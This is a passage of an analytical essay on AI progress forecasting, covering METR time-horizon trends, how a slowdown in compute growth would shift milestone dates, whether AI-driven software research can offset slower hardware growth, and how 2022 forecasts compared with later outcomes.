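To estimate future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that compute growth after 2030 would stay at the rate projected for 2029–2030. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

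AI systems then reach 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% success seven years later than the trend predicts. The projection is more than a year old, and readers can enter a different one in a web app that Whitfill and colleagues released with the paper.

### Why harder milestones slip more

Going from 8-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks takes log₂(167/8) ≈ 4.4 doublings of task length. At seven months per doubling, that is 31 months. If compute growth halves at the start, each doubling takes 14 months and the total is 61 months.

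Now suppose that compute growth halves only after 24 months. By then the horizon has completed 3.4 of the 4.4 doublings, and the last one takes 13 months instead of 7. The milestone arrives after 37 months, only 7 months late. In general,

delay = (T − S) × (1/f − 1)

where T is the date on the old trend, S the date when growth slows, and f the fraction of the old growth rate that remains. Only the part of the journey after S gets slower, so a milestone that is due soon after the slowdown is barely affected.

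Higher reliability works like a longer task. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than those at 50%, so a model needs a 50% horizon of roughly 835 hours before it can do month-long tasks 80% of the time. This adds 2.3 doublings, all of them in the slow period:

| Month-long tasks, starting from an 8-hour horizon | Doublings | Old trend | Growth halves at once | Growth halves after 24 months |
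|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 4.4 | 31 months | 61 months | 37 months |
| 80% success | 6.7 | 47 months | 94 months | 70 months |

In the last column, the delay is 7 months at 50% success and 23 months at 80%, so a forecaster who knows that one milestone will slip by four years can't add four years to the others.

### Horizons grew faster after 2024

Soon after the paper appeared, the data moved the other way. METR published two sets of doubling times in January 2026, one for its original tasks and one for an expanded set with more long tasks:

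| Period | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the acceleration comes from the change in tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. But the doubling time also falls when the original tasks are used.

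Short periods contain few models, so the estimated doubling time depends on where the analyst starts and ends each period. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Wiblin (July 2026) put it at seven months until mid-2024 and four months since then.

These estimates also became harder to make because the tasks had become too easy for the best models. METR (2026) noted that its results were growing more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake in its statistical model cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

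The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individuals would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

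Kinniment and colleagues updated the trend in November 2026 using a set that includes much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### What could explain the faster trend

If horizons and compute grow at nearly the same rate, they should double about equally often. The model is about the research compute of leading developers, so worldwide sales of AI chips are the wrong comparison. Quarterly chip sales have doubled every nine months since 2024, more slowly than in 2023, while horizons have doubled every four months or less.

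OpenAI's total compute doubled every six months from 2023 to 2025. If its research compute had doubled every four months, it would have grown eightfold a year while the total grew fourfold, so research's share of the total would have doubled each year. But Whitfill and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that most of OpenAI's compute already went to experiments in 2024, and a share above one half can't double.

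Anthropic comes closer, since its compute would double in just under five months if its spending on compute grew fourfold and price-performance improved 1.4-fold each year. Its models have several of the longest horizons, so some of the acceleration may come from a change in which company leads. The doubling time for 2026 is probably longer than five months, because chip rents rose that year.

Reinforcement learning is another candidate. The model assumes that training takes a fixed share of research compute, and developers broke that assumption when they expanded reinforcement learning from a low base. With Whitfill and colleagues' numbers, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months if training and experiment compute both grow fourfold a year. If training compute grows tenfold a year instead, the doubling time falls to 5.1 months. That pace cannot last, because training's share of compute would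 grow 2.5-fold a year. A share that starts at 10% would reach 62.5% after two years, and soon afterwards training compute could grow no faster than the total.

*METR Time Horizons* expected this slowdown to begin in 2026 or 2027. It estimated growth in early 2026 at about tenfold a year. A doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not begun by November.

Neither explanation quite reaches four months, which suggests that proportionality has partly failed. The slope comes from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which lacked the extensive reasoning training of the models that set the later records. Training on long tasks may lengthen horizons more per unit of compute than pretraining does. Automated research may also contribute. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably drove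 much of a recent speed-up at Anthropic.

The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes is a less likely cause, because horizons kept doubling quickly after Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached a one-hour horizon on METR's expanded tasks in early 2025.

The forecast depends on which explanation is right. If the acceleration came from a one-time shift of compute into reinforcement learning, the old relationship should return once the shift is complete. If each doubling of compute now lengthens horizons 1.5 times as much on a logarithmic scale as before, halving OpenAI's compute growth would increase the doubling time from four months to eight. Either way, 14 months is a pessimistic doubling time to assume if compute growth halves.

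### The lag between slower compute and slower progress

The model also assumes that progress responds to compute almost at once. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that some delay is unavoidable, if only because training takes time, but expect algorithmic progress to adjust within months.

One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects a much longer lag, because developers need time to learn how to carry out much larger training runs, including where to find the data and how to avoid failures. Researchers also keep finding improvements for a while with the compute they already have. The commenter guessed that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, and that if companies stopped adding compute and staff altogether, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

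The research equation shows how far apart these views are. If experimental compute has been growing fourfold a year and then stops growing, algorithmic progress falls to half its former rate after 1 / (λ × ln 4) years. With λ = 1, doubling experimental compute doubles the pace of progress, and the fall takes about nine months. For it to take two or three years, λ has to be around 0.3, so that doubling compute speeds up progress by only 23%. The commenter was also allowing for companies to make better use of what they have, which the equation leaves out, so λ could be higher than 0.3 even if the guess is right.

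The forecast for month-long tasks depends as much on how long progress takes to respond to a compute slowdown as on the size of the slowdown. If compute growth slows in 2028 and progress responds two years later, S in the delay formula becomes 2030. The original forecast had AI reaching 50% success on month-long tasks in mid-2029, before progress would slow, so that date would not change. It would slip to 2033 only if compute growth slowed sharply and progress responded quickly.

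A lag could also explain some of the acceleration since 2024. Developers may have needed a year or two to turn the chips from the 2023 sales surge into better models. If so, the slower growth in chip sales since 2024 should already be slowing the growth in horizons, unless leading developers have avoided the effect by taking a larger share of the chips. The November 2026 figures show no sign that growth in horizons has slowed.

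### New dates for month-long tasks

Suppose the best models in November 2026 have a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. Reaching 167 hours, or one working month, would take 2.1 more doublings at 50% success and 4.4 at 80% success.

| Doubling time | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (recent trend) | July 2027 | March 2028 |
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | February 2028 | June 2029 |
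| 14 months (old trend, with compute growth halved at once) | April 2029 | Early 2032 |

Even in the slowest case, AI completes month-long tasks half the time by 2029. Most of the doublings that a slowdown could have delayed have already happened. The starting point is now the weaker part of the calculation, because it comes from a press account of a working week and horizons this long are hard to measure. If the starting point is off by a factor of 2.3, the forecast needs 1.2 more or fewer doublings, which in the slowest case moves the date 17 months later or earlier, to September 2030 or late 2027.

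These dates are for tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google released about AI's work inside the two companies. Naam converted the best models' scores on a broad index of benchmarks to METR's scale and estimated that their 80% horizon in September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, so OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend imply.

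The comparison is limited because Naam had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead, and because some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Even a modest share of impossible tasks would make 80% success hard to reach at any length. But a gap of two orders of magnitude is too large to ignore, and it makes the forecast sensitive to compute growth again. Going from 12 minutes to a working month takes 9.7 doublings, which would take until August 2029 at 3.6 months each, May 2032 at 7 months and the start of 2038 at 14. A slowdown therefore matters much more for forecasts of month-long projects in real companies than for forecasts of METR's results.

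### How a slowdown spreads out the possible dates

Many forecasts depend on an unknown threshold, such as the amount of compute needed for transformative AI. A slowdown in compute growth changes the shape of such a forecast's probability distribution as well as its central date.

Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude of training compute, and that methods stay the same. Fourfold growth covers 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, so the chance of crossing the threshold in 2027 is 6%. Each year without a crossing rules out part of the range, so the chance rises to 7.3% in 2030. If growth then drops to 1.5-fold, compute covers only 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, and the chance in 2031 falls to 2.3%. With a lag, the peak would come a year or two later.

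| Chance that compute has passed the threshold | Fourfold growth throughout | 1.5-fold growth after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2028 | 2028 |
| 25% | Early 2031 | Mid-2031 |
| 50% | 2035 | 2045 |
| 75% | 2039 | 2059 |

The slowdown barely changes the early dates but delays the median by ten years. A forecaster can therefore give a substantial chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a median in the 2040s without contradiction. Two forecasters who agree about the next five years may also have medians a decade apart only because they disagree about compute growth after 2030.

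Slower compute growth also changes how much a forecaster should learn from a few years without a breakthrough. If compute has not passed the threshold by the end of 2030, the median remaining wait is about 6 years with fourfold growth and 22 years with 1.5-fold growth.

The discovery of new methods follows the same pattern if it depends on growth in experimental compute. If it depends more on the number of researchers or on time to think, the yearly chance of a discovery falls less after 2030.

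## Judging whether better software can offset slower growth in compute

Developers can get more out of their existing chips by finding better methods, and AI systems now do part of the searching. If software improved fast enough, a shortage of chips, power or money might hardly slow AI progress. This is the most serious objection to any forecast of a hardware-based delay, because it could hold even if compute growth slows as predicted.

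Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If compute growth then falls to 1.4-fold, roughly what better chips alone provide, algorithms have to become 12 / 1.4 = 8.6 times as efficient each year to keep effective compute growing at the same rate. On a logarithmic scale, that is about twice as fast as before (ln 8.6 / ln 3 ≈ 1.96).

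### How fast methods have improved

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a scaling law in which later models use parameters and text more efficiently. The compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold progress a year. The data cover only pretraining, so the estimate excludes gains from later training stages.

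A December 2025 analysis of models released since 2023 found much faster progress. It fitted a line for each of a dozen scores on an index of ten benchmarks, using only the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by a weighted average of about 60-fold. Estimates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The analyst forecast a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

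Much of the gap arises because the newer analysis measures how developers catch up to abilities that others have already demonstrated. These developers can train on a stronger model's output, and they know that the goal is reachable. Some also tune their models to the benchmarks, or use less compute in training by having the model generate more reasoning in use. The company with the best model has no stronger model to copy. To predict how fast the best models will improve on limited compute, a forecaster should start closer to 3 than to 60, though 3 is probably too low because it leaves out the later training stages.

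### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' work implies for 2012 to 2023. The individual innovations they tested in small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others they took from the literature added a further factor of less than ten.

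Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers, which nearly all current language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so small experiments understate it. By extrapolating to larger models, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of about 7,000-fold, most of it from this change.

Measured software progress can depend on growth in compute. Suppose one method's advantage over another doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the advantage grows 1.5-fold a year, and the usual measurements count this as algorithmic progress even if nobody invents anything. If training compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, the advantage grows 1.1-fold. A forecaster who assumes slower growth in compute but keeps algorithmic progress at its old rate would miss this slowdown.

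Developers may also need large experiments to discover such methods. Erdil (2025) argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that the most important innovations seem to work only at large scale. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage by comparing small models of different sizes, so researchers with little compute could sometimes spot a promising trend. They would still need large training runs to get the full benefit.

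### A feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has made the case that AI could speed up its own development without more hardware. Once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, better software lets the same chips run more of these researchers, or smarter ones, and they improve the software further. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The research equation behind Whitfill and colleagues' forecast can show this if AI labour, L, takes the place of experimental compute:

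dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × L^λ

If the number of chips is fixed, L grows in proportion to software efficiency A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is 1.2 and β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer, and the growth rate falls toward zero.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guessed that the loop had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

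Erdil's main reply in 2025 was that software research also needs experiments and data, which would become bottlenecks if they stayed the same while cognitive effort grew by many orders of magnitude. The loop would then probably stall. Erdil did not consider the argument very strong, and still gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months within a decade while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

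Davidson's side answers that a larger and smarter research staff would choose better experiments and run smaller ones, and that efficiency gains would let the same chips run more experiments. The argument about efficiency holds only if researchers can keep running experiments on models at a fixed level of capability. If they have to test each idea on models close to the current best, the compute needed per experiment may grow as fast as efficiency improves.

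### How well can labour replace compute?

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. If every experiment needs one researcher and one server, a laboratory with 100 of each gains nothing from hiring 900 more researchers. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other. A standard formula covers the cases in between:

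research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows what happens when labour multiplies and compute stays fixed, starting from one unit of each. The equal weights are for illustration.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

A compute bottleneck can therefore prevent an explosion in research and still allow better software to offset a hardware slowdown. At σ = 0.5, unlimited AI labour doubles research output, which is about the increase needed in the opening example. But the doubling would happen only once, and its effect would fade as ideas got harder to find.

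In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how much OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from staff to compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their basic model gave a σ well above 1, so labour could replace compute. Their second model measured compute by how many experiments the size of the largest models it could run, and gave a σ near zero.

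The same history can give both answers, depending on whether compute is measured in FLOP or in experiments the size of the largest training run. Suppose the price of a FLOP falls tenfold relative to wages, and companies respond by using 100 times as many FLOP per researcher. The response is twice as large as the price change on a logarithmic scale, so σ = 2. But if the largest training run has also grown 100-fold, an experiment of that size now costs ten times as much relative to wages. Each researcher still has as many of these experiments as before, despite the change in price, so σ = 0.

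Which of the two models is better depends on whether useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Gundlach and colleagues' result gives some support to the second model, but neither estimate deserves much confidence, because four companies provide few observations and none of them had AI that could do a researcher's job.

### How much of the research does AI do?

By 2026 there was direct evidence of how much AI research and development AI itself performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking this share. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "led" 26% of this work at the company in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. According to the Chinese technology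 site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, sorted them into categories, had Claude study how staff did each kind of task, and had a separate Claude evaluator rate the level of automation.

The 26% figure is a share of work, not a measure of speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did everything else at their old pace, the work would take 74% as long, a 1.35-fold speed-up. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also collaborated on most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check the results. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation in which Claude plausibly comes close to fully automating the work by the end of 2027. The extrapolation assumes constant growth and is based on a few months of Claude's own ratings.

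The volume of code is an even weaker guide. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, analysed the case where the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and every idea still needs as much other work as before, cutting coding time to zero at most doubles the number of ideas tested. Much of a 45-fold increase would then have to be code that was not worth writing before.

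### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its central estimate was that Anthropic had improved its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

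Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The case for a faster trend relies partly on models that Anthropic has not released.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If so, without AI's help, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

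Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz reports that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the redactions. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year. The assessment is therefore good evidence that AI speeds up research when compute is growing quickly, but weak evidence about what happens when compute grows more slowly.

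### Google's two accounts

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

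Google's leaders sounded more optimistic. On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He meant AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim this process runs on its own.

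The situation may have changed in the intervening weeks, since Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But the more optimistic account goes back to at least mid-October, when, as 凤凰网科技's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026) shows, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was already describing a self-improvement loop. The two accounts can both be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to each new model without raising the overall rate of progress. Frequent releases do not show that the rate has risen. Google's October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it rests on a measured trend and the later remarks do not.

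### What the speed-up could offset

The table combines METR's estimates with the opening example. It assumes that progress is proportional to growth in the logarithm of effective compute, and that any acceleration so far came from better methods. Compute growth then drops from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year. Each entry gives the new rate of progress as a multiple of the old one.

| Speed-up before the slowdown | Software keeps its new pace | Software slows in proportion to compute |
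|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1.1-fold | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1.4-fold | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1.9-fold | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A 1.4-fold speed-up is enough to offset the hardware slowdown if software keeps improving at the same pace, but if experiments are the bottleneck, even a 1.9-fold speed-up leaves progress at half its old rate.

Whether software can offset slower compute growth hardly affects when AI will complete METR's month-long tasks, because it is already so close. The question matters far more for month-long projects inside real companies, if Naam's estimate that AI is still 9.7 doublings away is right. Suppose compute growth had slowed in September 2026, after a 1.9-fold speed-up. If software kept its pace, the horizon would double every 4.7 months and reach a working month in mid-2030. If software slowed in proportion, the horizon would double every 15 months and reach a working month at the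 end of 2038. Compute growth is unlikely to slow that soon, so the real gap between the two dates should be smaller than eight years.

### Erdil's longer wait and Patel's shorter one

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, still expects full automation to take much longer than most people in the field do. In April 2025, Erdil's median estimate for automating all remote work was about 20 years away. Besides the experiment bottleneck, Erdil argued that research involves more than writing code and interpreting results, and is messier, so it should not be much easier to automate than remote work in general. Erdil also expected AI to become slower and more expensive as it took on longer and more varied tasks. Finally, extrapolating Nvidia's revenue growth suggested that AI would take seven to eight years to earn as much as all remote workers, and growth that fast usually slows.

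By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of a software-only feedback loop that runs for many orders of magnitude at 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. The gap is narrower than one would expect from their forecast dates, and both thought even the lower probability justified serious planning.

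Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the debate, expects a much shorter wait. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind over about three months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's assessment, Anthropic's 26%, and OpenAI's report that its heaviest internal users increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day over the summer.

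AI's progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind most. AI systems could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Ord has pointed out that they are still better at answering well-defined questions than at asking new ones. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, where developers mainly want to know whether a method works and don't need a theory of why it works.

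The comparison is imperfect because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a training method may take a large run on scarce chips. Patel's example of an overlooked idea is the transformer, which Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher at Anthropic, thinks people could have invented two years earlier. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the transformer would have been less useful on the smaller computers of 2015.

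## Comparing past assumptions with what happened

Forecasters have been publishing figures for chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress since 2020, and enough time has passed to check many of them. Nobody can yet say whether Erdil's or Patel's date for full automation is more accurate.

### Scoring inputs separately from the conclusion

A forecaster can predict the right date from wrong assumptions if the errors happen to cancel. Suppose a forecaster expects compute to grow fourfold a year and algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient, so that effective compute grows 5.2-fold. If compute actually grows 2.6-fold and algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute still grows 5.2-fold, and the predicted date may be exactly right. The errors may not cancel in the same forecaster's next prediction.

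A forecaster can catch this by comparing predicted and actual growth for each input on a logarithmic scale. The errors for the inputs then sum to the total error, which shows how much each input contributed.

METR's trend had the opposite problem, with a roughly right input but a wrong result. The best models had a time horizon of about one hour in early 2025. If that had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 8 hours by November 2026, but the actual figure was closer to a working week. The forecast missed because the relationship between compute and time horizons changed, while compute kept growing at about the same rate. OpenAI's total grew about fourfold in 2025, as it had in 2024. Someone who looked only at the result might have wrongly concluded that the supply of chips had grown faster than expected.

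### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, and 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts. Three of the questions resembled inputs to biological anchors, and Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the answers with Cotra's figures. A second analysis by Hadshar compares the answers with the 2023 defaults of Epoch AI's Direct Approach.

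| Input | Superforecasters | Experts | Cotra | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | not compared here | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | not comparable |
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2024 | $1 billion in 2025 | $60 million in 2023 |
| Later growth in that cost, per year | 6–11% | 6–20% | 32% | 34–91% |
| Algorithmic progress, per year | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | 1.6- to 4.5-fold |

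The tournament's questions did not exactly match Cotra's assumptions. Participants forecast the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The question about algorithms covered only image recognition. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these questions, far fewer than the tournament's 169 participants.

The differences greatly changed the predicted dates. With the superforecasters' median inputs, Cotra's model put transformative AI at around 2090 instead of 2050. The Direct Approach, whose default median was then 2036, gave 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and 2052 with the experts'. In both models, growth in spending made the most difference.

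With the superforecasters' figures, Cotra's model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer was 3.75% when the organisers asked them directly. That question used a stricter definition, a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Even so, correcting their hardware figures might not have changed their minds much.

### How quickly events overtook the figures

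The superforecasters' spending forecast proved too low within about a year. They expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. By 2023, computing power per dollar had also passed Cotra's figure for 2025 and the superforecasters' figure for 2024.

Epoch AI replaced its own default for growth in spending after only five months, moving to a much higher range in October 2023. Even forecasters who extended past trends had started with assumptions that were too low.

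Developers rarely publish training costs, so the comparison for 2026 is easier in FLOP. The superforecasters' price and spending figures imply a largest run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, barely more than GPT-4, released in March 2023, had used. For 2030, Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* reports that both groups expected the most expensive run to cost around $100–180 million. If the price of compute halved every 4.1 years, as the superforecasters' answers imply, that budget would buy 2 × 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 exceeded that range in 2025, about five years early, using about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

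Whether Grok 4's training cost exceeded the 2030 forecast depends on the price assumed for the chips. At a rent of $2 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilisation, the training would have cost about $700 million, roughly four times the top of the forecast. At the lower price in Cotra's model, it would have cost $130 million, within the forecast. Both figures are below the $1 billion that Cotra expected by 2025, though a developer may have spent that much on a run it did not disclose.

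### Did they assume no change, or argue for a limit?

In the teams' written reasons, several forecasters noted that the cost of the largest runs had stayed around $10 million for a few years and applied a modest multiplier to that figure. They expected the cost to grow by only 6% to 11% a year after 2024, which is close to assuming no change.

Outdated information made the hardware forecasts worse. In one team, five of eight forecasters based their predictions on old chip prices, and most of the team predicted that future prices would be higher than those already available to buyers.

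Other forecasters argued for specific limits. One team started from an earlier finding that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The team calculated that at that pace a single run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of the biggest companies. This was a good reason to expect tenfold growth to end, but it didn't rule out slower growth, including the roughly fourfold annual growth in training compute that followed.

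Another argument concerned data. DeepMind's Chinchilla results had shown that large models needed more text than developers had been using, and one team concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. The need for more text was real, but it did not yet limit developers. GPT-4 came out less than five months after the tournament closed, with about 65 times the training compute of GPT-3.

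Cotra also reasoned from limits, but used them to estimate how far spending could rise. She considered how much cash the largest technology companies held, how much they could borrow, and what the Apollo and Manhattan projects had cost as a share of the US economy. From this she concluded that a company might spend $100 billion on one training run by 2040. This gave her a reason to expect spending to grow and then slow. Most of the tournament's spending forecasts included neither a date by which spending would reach a limit nor an explanation of why companies that could afford to spend more would not.

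Discussion may have made the experts less accurate. According to a comment on Planned Obsolescence's article, the experts initially forecast much higher spending than the superforecasters did, then lowered their forecasts after talking. Someone who replied suspected groupthink among the superforecasters. The experts may instead have found the arguments about limits persuasive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions whose answers were known, and found that participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that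 level by then.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. A forecaster who habitually predicts little change can therefore be accurate on most subjects but badly wrong about AI spending.

### Where Cotra's inputs went wrong

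In Cotra's model, effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 10.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the gap came from algorithmic progress (forecast at 1.3-fold a year, later estimated at 3-fold) and the rest from compute (forecast at 2.8-fold, later estimated at 3.6-fold). Astral Codex Ten notes that her figures for spending and price were close but that she left out the growing length of training runs. Longer runs added about 1.4-fold a year, which could account for the whole gap in compute.

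Her starting point for 2025 erred the other way. At the price she assumed, a billion dollars would have bought 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than seven times the compute of Grok 4. She expected a larger run than anyone is known to have carried out, but much less improvement in methods than occurred. These errors partly offset each other, which someone who scored only the combined result would have missed.

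The superforecasters were the furthest off on spending, but they came closer than Cotra did on algorithms. Their median answer implied that the compute needed for a given result would halve every 1.6 years, compared with 2 to 3.5 years in her model. Epoch AI estimated in December 2022 that it had historically halved every nine months. The comparison slightly favours the superforecasters, because Cotra had deliberately slowed her rate to allow for a harder and vaguer goal than image recognition.

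The analyst John Crox entered Epoch AI's figures in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, and the median date moved from 2043 to 2030. The new date matches what many forecasters now believe, and Astral Codex Ten treats the shift as a sign that the model's structure was sound. Agreement with other forecasts is weaker evidence of that than a correct prediction would be, and 2030 has not arrived. The original model also gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had warned that it was overconfident because it used single values for price and algorithmic progress instead of ranges.

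### How AI 2027 has fared

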